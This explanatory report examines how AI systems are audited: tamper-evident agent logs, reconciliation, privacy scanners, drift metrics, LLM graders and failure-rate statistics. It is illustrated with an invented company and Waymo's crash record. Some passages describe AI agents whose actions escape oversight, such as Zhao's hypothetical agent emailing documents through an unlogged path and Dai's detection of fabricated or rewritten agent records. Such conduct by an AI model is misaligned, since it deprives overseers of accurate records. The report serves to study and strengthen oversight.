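Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one AI examiner flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones.

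Some designers do not try to show that their records are complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs of AI agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing records cannot show that none are missing. If the assistant had sent one extra reply in July that nobody approved and the software did not log, the logs, signatures and outside timestamps would be the same as if it had not sent that reply. Any check that uses only those records would give the same result in both cases, so it can never establish that a person approved every reply.

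One logged reply without an approval is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is harder because the checker needs independent records in which any unapproved reply would have appeared.

### Finding what is missing

Sequence numbers are the simplest partial remedy. If the log jumps from entry 1,041 to entry 1,043, entry 1,042 is missing. But the logger cannot number an event that never reaches it, so numbering should start as early in the process as possible. For example, if the client's own help desk issues the ticket numbers, the client can ask ACME for the log entry for each ticket.

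Reconciliation compares the log with a record that someone else keeps. Suppose the model supplier's July invoice shows 155,400 calls and ACME's log has 155,000 drafts. The other 400 may be retries or staff experiments, but ACME has to account for them. The invoice is useful evidence because the supplier charges by the call and has no reason to leave any out. Matching individual calls is better than matching totals, because a missing entry and a duplicate cancel out in a total.

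Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The signature on the agent's log is valid, and the log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, its entry may have gone missing, or a person may have used the account. Zhao therefore calls the fourth email "undecidable" and recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. Even then, a gateway log can prove completeness only if no email can bypass the gateway.

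Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation more systematically. They kept a second ledger, outside the harness's control, that recorded all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. They counted ledger items missing from the harness's record as omissions, and items found only in the harness's record as fabrications or rewrites. On records from a model they had not used before, and with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier round found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exemptions that they had partly written after reading those records.

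The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and concerned only code, so the detection rates may not carry over to customer support. The comparison could also miss falsified data in any setting. When the researchers falsified a test result before it reached either the model or the harness's record, the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result. Only the separate record of processes revealed the falsification, by showing that the test had failed.

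An operator could rewrite the second ledger too. Dai and colleagues therefore fetched the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Copies held by ACME's supplier could be used for the same kind of check for as long as the supplier keeps them.

A third check is to plant test events. The client could send tickets from invented customers, each with a made-up phone number, and later ask ACME for the entries. The phone numbers would also test the scanner for personal data. A clean result does not prove the log is complete, because a logger that drops one ticket in a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance of recording all of fifty planted ones. If ACME can recognise the planted tickets, the check reveals accidental gaps but not deliberate ones. Zhao proposes a similar test of the checkers, which would plant known violations, remove entries, re-sign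 the shortened log and count the correct verdicts, but has not yet run it.

### Deleting personal data from a log that must not change

The person whose number leaked may ask ACME to erase it. If the text of the draft is part of the chain, erasing the number breaks the chain at that point. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the software clears the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries, and adds a new entry to record that the content was cleared. The chain still passes verification because it never covered the encrypted content directly.

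Someone could still work out a phone number from the remaining hash by guessing. To prevent this, the software adds a salt, a long random value, to the text before hashing it. ACME would use a new salt for each ticket, store it with the text and delete both together, so that nobody could then test guesses against the hash.

It is less clear whether the remaining hash is still personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), final since July, treat even a salted hash of personal data as personal data. They add that once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, as long as the algorithm remains secure and no copy of the salt has leaked. One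 passage recommends keyed hashes as a way to prove that data existed, while a later passage advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because erasure requests are hard to grant. Parts of the guidelines also don't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself, so ACME can use them only as a guide.

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the same day, follow a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. By that reasoning, a hash could be personal data for ACME, which has the salt, and anonymous for an independent witness with no realistic way to get the salt. But if the witness only processes the hash on ACME's behalf, the hash has the same status for the witness as for ACME.

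These guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law may also change. *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the board opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

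ACME would be safest to treat every hash as personal data at least until it has deleted the salt. Before it writes the first entry, ACME also has to decide which fields to keep out of the chain. The fallback entry for ticket 48213, for example, contains the customer number C-1874 in readable form. If the chain covers that number directly, ACME cannot erase it later without breaking the chain.

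## Turning records into measured results

A complete and unaltered log for July does not by itself establish whether ACME kept personal data out of its drafts. Someone has to decide what to count, how to count it and how high the count may go. TS 104 008, the ETSI specification on continuous auditing, gives a procedure for these decisions and works through two examples. The first is the support-ticket assistant. In the second, another invented company, ACME Retail Analytics, forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop.

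### From requirement to conformity status

| Step | Support-ticket assistant | Sales forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity specification (the applicable rules, gathered in one document) | No readable personal data in outputs or logs | Continuous monitoring of drift that affects predictions |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy, accountability | Robustness, accuracy |
| Risk | Data breach, legal penalties | Unsold stock or empty shelves |
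| Requirement | The same ban, checked weekly and at each deployment | Detect and address significant drift, checked daily and at each deployment |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data | Population stability index |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 0.20 |
| Measurement | A model that recognises names, plus a search for patterns such as phone numbers | Comparison of training data with recent data |
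| Reported result | 0.3%, "pass" | 0.27, "fail" |
| Status | Conformant | Non-conformant (temporary) |

The entries from quality dimensions to measurement form a machine-readable document that also configures the checking software. Stakeholders approve this document before the first assessment, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the rules. The software then runs each assessment and writes the report. A scheduled date, a new model or an event such as a sudden loss of performance can start a new assessment. The system receives a conformity status if the values meet the thresholds, and otherwise loses the status or gets a lower one.

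A reader can trace a result back through the metric and the requirement to the law or standard behind it. ETSI wants a documented risk behind every requirement, but in both examples the risks appear only in the introductory descriptions and have no record of their own. This makes it hard to check whether a limit of 0.5 per cent is proportionate to the harm a leak could do.

### Continuous assessment and periodic audits

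Traditional audits take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page on the method by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. ACME could release several versions of its assistant in that time, and a leak that began just after one audit could continue until the next. The speed of detection under continuous auditing depends on the schedule, which is weekly for the assistant, although ETSI (2026) promised detection of non-conformities "in real time" when it announced the specification in January.

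The two methods also rely on human judgement at different points. In a periodic audit of the kind described in the guideline ISO 19011, auditors collect evidence and then decide what it means. Under ETSI's method, people exercise most of their judgement when writing the specification, which software then applies. Any mistake in the specification therefore recurs every week. ACME's specification covers only personal data, so the assistant could invent refund policies throughout the summer and remain conformant, whereas an auditor who read fifty drafts would probably notice the invented policies.

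Few companies build every part of an AI system. If ACME rents its language model, it cannot inspect the supplier's data or tests. Under ETSI's approach, the supplier runs its own assessment and makes the results available to ACME's software, which treats the supplier's status as one more measurement. The supplier can do the same with its own suppliers. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance", in which each company attests to its own part.

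The chain makes responsibilities clearer, but the whole system can fail even when each component passes. On ticket 48213, the language model and the order store could each have passed, because the leak came from the fallback rule that connected them. A bare status also omits the underlying figures, so ACME could not tell whether "conformant" was based on fifty tests or ten thousand.

A certification body can connect to the same stream of results and let software renew or revoke a certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". The provider is liable for the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the rules correctly. Because no person checks the results before the software acts, the soundness of its decisions depends heavily on whether a figure such as 0.3 per cent means what it appears to mean.

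### Testing the pass at 0.3 per cent

ETSI's metric pools outputs with log entries. Ticket 48213 produced one draft and six log entries. If that ratio is typical and only drafts leak, a pooled rate of 0.3 per cent means 2.1 per cent of drafts contain personal data. The assistant would still pass with leaks in 3.5 per cent of drafts, or about 5,400 drafts a month at ACME's volume. A separate rate for drafts would keep log entries from diluting the result.

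Suppose the figure covers only drafts, and ACME found 3 leaks in a random sample of 1,000. Another sample from the same month might have contained one leak or seven. The 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Its lower end is the rate at which only 2.5 per cent of samples would contain 3 or more leaks, and its upper end is the rate at which only 2.5 per cent would contain 3 or fewer. The interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent, so the limit of 0.5 per cent is well inside it.

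A larger sample would narrow the interval. With 15 leaks in 5,000 drafts, the observed rate would still be 0.3 per cent, but the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.49 per cent, with its upper end just below the limit. If ACME scanned every draft, the July figure would have no sampling error, but the August rate would still be uncertain.

A small sample can also produce the wrong status. With 1,000 drafts a week, an assistant that actually leaks in 0.8 per cent of drafts would pass in about 19 per cent of weeks. One with an actual rate of 0.3 per cent would fail in about 8 per cent of weeks, or four times a year, and an automatic certificate would lapse each time even though nothing was wrong.

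### Correcting for the scanner's errors

A scanner misses some leaks and raises some false alarms. The observed rate is therefore a mixture:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of leaking drafts that the scanner flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean drafts that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in this form:

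true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

An observed rate of 0.3 per cent can then mean quite different things:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 60% | 0% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.33% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 0% |

In the second row the assistant is exactly at its limit. In the last row it leaks nothing, and every alarm is false. ETSI explains the threshold only in terms of false alarms. Zero would be ideal, but detection tools make mistakes, so the engineers accepted anything below 0.5 per cent. This reasoning justifies tolerating some alarms but not actual leaks, and it doesn't account for leaks the scanner misses.

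A detection rate of 60 per cent is realistic. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured a rate of 63 per cent for OpenAI's privacy-filter model on 100 synthetic samples. Microsoft's Presidio combines name recognition with pattern search, as ACME's scanner does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Presidio found 89 per cent of personal details in one set of texts and 78 per cent in a less familiar set. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7 per cent of the most sensitive details, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the rates vary this much, ACME cannot rely on a published figure and has to measure its own scanner's rate.

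False alarms vary as well. On transcripts of maths tutoring, only a quarter of Presidio's alarms were correct, as *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports, because the tool mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Order numbers could confuse ACME's scanner in the same way. (These studies count individual details, whereas ACME counts drafts. A draft with three phone numbers gives the scanner three chances, so the rates do not transfer exactly.)

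A person can easily weed out false alarms by reading the three flagged drafts, but would have to read the other 997 to find missed leaks. ACME could instead estimate how many leaks were missed by planting some in test drafts, though planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones.

The scanner's errors also widen the interval. Even if ACME knew that the scanner finds 60 per cent of leaks and raises no false alarms, 3 detections in 1,000 drafts would give a range of about 0.10 to 1.46 per cent. But ACME would have to estimate both rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this extra uncertainty. If the scanner had caught 60 of 100 planted leaks and flagged none of 1,000 clean drafts, the formula would give a range from zero to about 1.5 per cent.

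Lee and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, with 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. Intervals that ignored the detector's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

### What a reader needs in order to judge the pass

ETSI's rules require whoever sets up a measurement to identify known sources of uncertainty, and recommend quantifying the variability, for example with confidence intervals. If the measuring tool contains AI, as ACME's name recogniser does, the assessment must cover that too. But the measurement record in the example has no entry for uncertainty, and the printed excerpt of the report gives only the value, the threshold, the verdict and a link to the evidence.

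A more useful report on the assistant might contain these lines, with invented figures:

```
drafts_checked   10,000 of 155,000, chosen at random
flagged          30; a person confirmed all 30
scanner          version 2.2; found 90 of 150 planted leaks
estimated_rate   0.5%  (95% interval 0.3% to 0.7%)
limit            0.5%; pass only if the whole interval is below it
result           not shown to pass
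```

The raw rate is still 0.3 per cent. The fifth line is as important as the statistics, because the same data would pass if ACME required only that the estimate not exceed the limit. The report should also give a separate result for log entries, explain how the weekly scans combine into one monthly figure, and list any scan that did not run.

A detection rate for each type of data would also help. In *Mind the Gap*, the best detector overall, a language model, found 78 per cent of people's names in the less familiar texts, while the older tool spaCy found 95 per cent.

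### The drift alarm at 0.27

In the second example, the danger is that shoppers change their habits and the forecasts go wrong. ACME Retail Analytics monitors this with the population stability index, a measure that banks use to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those in the data behind their scoring models. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

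PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The analyst divides one input, such as the price of an order, into bins. For each bin j, q is its share of the training data and p its share of recent data. With three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Price | Training share | Production share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 |
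| **Total** | | | **0.241** |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. ACME's limit of 0.20 is stricter, so an index of 0.24 would fail even though the rule counts it as a small change. The 0.27 that ETSI reports exceeds both thresholds. A forecasting model has many inputs, and ETSI does not identify the one that produced this value or explain how ACME combined them.

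The rule of thumb ignores the amount of data. With ten bins and only 50 records, random variation alone produces an average index of roughly 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanged dataset with 14 inputs for 30 days and applied a limit of 0.2. There were false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, about 12 with 150, fewer than 2 with 200, and almost none with larger batches. Singh also recommends stricter significance levels to reduce false alarms from other drift tests, but the detailed results show the same number of alarms with and without them.

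An online shop would normally have far more than 200 records a day, so ACME's alarm is unlikely to be due to chance, particularly as the index stayed above the limit for three consecutive days. For smaller datasets, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better way to set the limit. The analyst draws many random samples of the right size from the training shares, computes the index for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

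With very large datasets, standard significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A common test rejects the hypothesis of no change, although the difference hardly matters to a bank. The population stability index for this change is only about 0.0001. However, the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset but not in the other.

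### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

The index compares only the model's inputs, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts were right. If shoppers switch to expensive products that the model already forecasts well, the index rises even though accuracy holds. If a competitor halves its prices, sales may collapse while every input looks the same, and the index would stay near zero as the forecasts failed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance.

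Leest and colleagues point out that a shift in the inputs can also mean either that the customers changed or that something broke in the software that prepares the data. For example, a failed link between two tables can make thousands of active customers appear inactive. Retraining may help if the customers changed, but if the link failed, someone needs to repair it.

ACME's corrective plan goes straight to retraining the model and adjusting how the software scales its inputs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) is more cautious, proposing that the system alert a person and watch more closely if a detector signals drift but the model has not become measurably worse, or if there are too few labelled examples to retrain safely.

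ACME learns its actual sales within about a week, so it could have checked whether its forecasts had become worse. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasts, a detector that monitored forecast errors caught 92 per cent of drifts but took 12 days to distinguish them from ordinary variation. Mild drift raised the error from 4.8 to 12.6 per cent of total demand, and automatic repair reduced it to 6.9 per cent. Severe drift raised it to 21.7 per cent, and repair reduced it only to 9.8 per cent. The input index is therefore useful as an early warning, provided that someone later compares it with the forecast errors.

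### When correct answers arrive late or never

For many systems, the correct answers arrive much later than they do for a sales forecaster. In the credit example by du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank needs 12 months to learn which borrowers default. A fraud may be discovered only through a complaint or a reversed payment. For ACME's assistant, someone has to compare a summary with the customer's message to know whether it was accurate.

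Several methods estimate performance without waiting for the correct answers to new cases. Importance weighting takes old cases with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble current inputs. It assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and reuses the old answer, assuming that the recorded inputs changed while the real outcomes stayed the same.

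Leest and colleagues tested both methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They simulated a change in customers' behaviour, a failed link between tables, and both at once. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. These are the average errors of the estimates:

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
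|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but otherwise did worse than assuming that nothing had happened. An operator who reports an estimated accuracy therefore needs to state the assumption it depends on and the evidence for that assumption.

Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90 per cent, perhaps 90 per cent of them are right. Raw confidence is usually too high, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, first adjust it, separately for each class, to match known results. On real-world image classification, their tool reduced the estimation error by 43 per cent compared with earlier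 methods. *FMMO* (2026) points out that the whole approach still relies on the model's confidence rather than on correct answers. The estimate therefore will not show when a model has become confidently wrong in a new way.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, instead use disagreement between several predictive models to try to raise an alarm only when a shift harms performance. They tested the method on hospital patient data and other datasets. An alarm gives an operator a reason to investigate, but the method can miss a failure when the models make the same mistake.

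Some companies monitor conversations by tracking qualities such as the consistency of replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this unreliable in 30 long dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy had been lost. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy fell, because the failing model's replies became more alike, so an alert for falling consistency would not have gone off.

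None of these methods removes the need for correct answers. ACME could have people check 200 randomly chosen summaries a month. The resulting error rate would be rough, but it would not depend on assumptions about what changed.

### Language models as graders

Human checking is slow, so many companies use a second language model to grade the first one's outputs. ACME might use the second model to check whether each summary matches the customer's message. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question in the field, and recent measurements suggest that the right balance depends heavily on the task.

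*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 87 per cent of the similar pairs and 97 per cent of the dissimilar ones. That is accurate enough to measure a common property, but it could be useless for a rare fault. A grader that wrongly flags 3 per cent of clean drafts produces false alarms at ten times the leak rate ACME reported.

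Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a worse case at their own company, which runs an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. They compared the assistant's automated quality gate with human review of randomly generated test conversations. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while the human reviewer confirmed 23 defects, such as mistakes in the basket contents.

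The grading model had detected many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about baskets and order confirmations under "brand voice". A low score could not fail a conversation anyway, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The results are much stronger evidence about how the company connected its grader than about how well language models detect faults. The test conversations also contained more difficult cases than ordinary traffic would.

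The Rogan–Gladen correction can fix a grader's figures only within limits. When the gate reports zero faults, there is nothing to scale up, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero count cannot bound the true rate without human checks. When the detection rate is barely above the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the interval can widen sharply, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate in July as in the test that measured them. ACME would have to repeat that test after the grader changes, and probably after the assistant changes.

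For rare faults, it may be better to estimate the rate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a corrected grader makes the estimate more precise for the same number of human labels. By their formula, a grader that is right 95 per cent of the time on both good and bad outputs improves precision only if the true rate is between about 6 and 94 per cent. A leak rate near 0.5 per cent is far below that range. The grader could still help by finding individual leaks for someone to fix.

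### When the threshold becomes the target

Once a certificate or a contract depends on staying below 0.5 per cent, ACME has a reason to lower the reported figure as well as the number of leaks. This is often called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. ACME could dilute the pooled rate with extra log entries that contain no personal data, use a less sensitive scanner, or take a second sample after a bad first one.

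The same thing can happen without dishonesty. Suppose ACME adjusts the assistant's instructions every time the scanner finds a leak. The leaks that remain will increasingly be the kind the scanner misses. In *REDACT*, Presidio found only 2 per cent of partial identifiers and 7 per cent of disguised ones. The same scanner could therefore detect a smaller share of leaks from month to month while the reported leak rate fell.

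The sales forecaster has a similar problem. Its index compares recent data with training data, so retraining on recent data lowers the index almost automatically. ETSI relies on the next assessment cycle to confirm that a correction worked, but here that cycle would show a pass even if the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

Incentives can also discourage better measurement. If ACME replaced a scanner that finds 60 per cent of leaks with one that finds 90 per cent, the reported leak rate for an assistant with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would rise from 0.3 to 0.45 per cent. ACME's customers would see a 50 per cent increase even though the true rate had not changed.

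Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a provider from choosing one to suit the result. Under ETSI's method, stakeholders approve the threshold beforehand, and the provider must justify it by the system's intended use, its setting and its risk class. If ACME also published the document with an outside timestamp, anyone could confirm that the threshold was set at 0.5 per cent before July began.

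The result also depends on the sampling method, the scanner version, the bins and the rule for borderline results, so ACME should fix these as well as the limit. In the forecasting example, the report mentions three consecutive days above the threshold, but the metric's definition contains no three-day rule, so a reader cannot tell whether one or two days would have counted as a failure. ETSI's examples also mark the metric and its threshold as non-confidential but the measurement method as confidential, so outsiders might see the 0.5 per cent threshold without learning how ACME arrived at the 0.3.

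A client may have good reason to keep some details of the test secret from ACME, because ACME could tune its scanner to find the planted leaks if it knew exactly what they were. The client could publish the number and general type of leaks in advance and reveal the individual cases only after the test.

Limits and scanners will still have to change as systems and risks do. When ACME replaces its scanner, it could run the old and new versions on the same drafts for a month and publish both results. Customers would then see how much of the rise from 0.3 to 0.45 per cent came from the new scanner.

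## How much trouble-free operation proves

At ACME's volume, a limit of 0.5 per cent allows 25 leaking drafts a day. For a worse failure, such as sending one customer another's complete order history, clients would want a far lower limit, perhaps one draft in 10,000 or one in a million. ACME may see no such failure in all of July. How low a failure rate that clean record supports depends on the number of drafts and on several assumptions that are easy to forget.

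### From zero failures to a claimed rate

Suppose the assistant fails in a share r of its tasks, and one task's outcome has no bearing on another's. The probability of n tasks in a row without a failure is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, ACME needs n to be so large that an assistant with a rate of exactly r would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. With C for the confidence level, (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore

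n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r)

| Claimed rate | Clean tasks needed, 95% confidence | Clean tasks needed, 99% confidence | Time at 5,000 tasks a day, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | Under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 600 days |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of failure-free drafts needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed failure rate. If all of ACME's 155,000 drafts in July were free of the failure, they would support a claim that it occurs in no more than about one in 52,000 drafts. The 95 per cent means that an assistant with a higher failure rate would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of producing that many drafts without the failure. It is not the probability that this assistant meets the claim.

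A single failure raises the number of tasks required by more than half. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, ACME would need about 47,400 tasks with one failure and about 63,000 with two. These figures hold only if ACME decides in advance how many failures to allow. If it plans to stop after 30,000 tasks without a failure, but to continue to 47,400 if there is one failure, an assistant that fails at exactly the one-in-10,000 limit has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, because it gets two attempts.

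Systems that meet the claim often fail such a test too. An assistant that fails on average once in 20,000 tasks has half the failure rate the claim allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure.

### The limits of observation

For the most dangerous uses, the required rates are so low that the formula gives absurd answers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They ask what a clean run implies about the future for an observer who starts with practically no knowledge of the software. After a failure-free time t₀, the probability of surviving a further time t is

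t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To have an even chance of running for a billion more, it would need to have already run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure.

Testing more copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough to make testing practical when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take over a million years on average with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

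Finding and repairing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on how dependable a system can be shown to be, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, they deny having set one and call it absurd to think that all systems share the same limit. By then, cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the doubt had partly shifted to whether the test set-up, and whatever judges the outputs, could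 be trusted.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet was no worse on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe in terms of deaths or injuries, especially before they went on sale.

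### The record of a driverless fleet

Ten years later, one fleet has covered almost that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events and which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They treat the human rate as known.

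| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences of this size. It is harder to tell whether the comparison is fair. The human injury figure is adjusted upward because police never hear of an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

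Many of Waymo's cars also travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The similar fall in crashes that deploy an airbag is a good answer to the objection, since empty cars cannot explain it.

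Other limits are harder to dismiss. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive ones. The results therefore support the claim that the fleet is safer than the current mix of drivers on city streets, but not that it is safer than a careful driver.

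The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of an earlier period. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. This estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75 per cent (Carrier Management, 2026). The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because mileage for the other companies was unavailable. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so even this outside check depends on the company's cooperation.

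The results for single cities are less stable. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found crash rates 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods, but a claim that the cars are safer in San Francisco could refer to either figure.

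At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate statistical test of fatal crashes, and counts them with serious injuries. It also drove its miles while running a public service, so its record does not refute Kalra and Paddock's point about proving safety before release.

### What the formula takes for granted

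Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an online discussion from December 2025 in which Strigini defended the argument about driverless miles. Strigini wrote that the argument works "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". It also requires failures to be detected and tasks to be independent.

ACME can count only the failures that someone notices. If it notices 60 per cent of them, supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 tasks takes 50,000 tasks with no noticed failure, instead of 30,000. If it notices 10 per cent, the claim takes 300,000. Crashes are likely to be noticed because the cars' sensors detect them and operators must report even minor contact. An invented refund policy in a polite reply can easily be missed, since a customer who believes it has no reason to complain.

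Tasks are not independent when they resemble each other. Suppose ACME's 30,000 clean tickets came from 300 shops, each sending its own query 100 times, and the assistant always treats identical queries alike. ACME has then seen only 300 different cases, which support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100.

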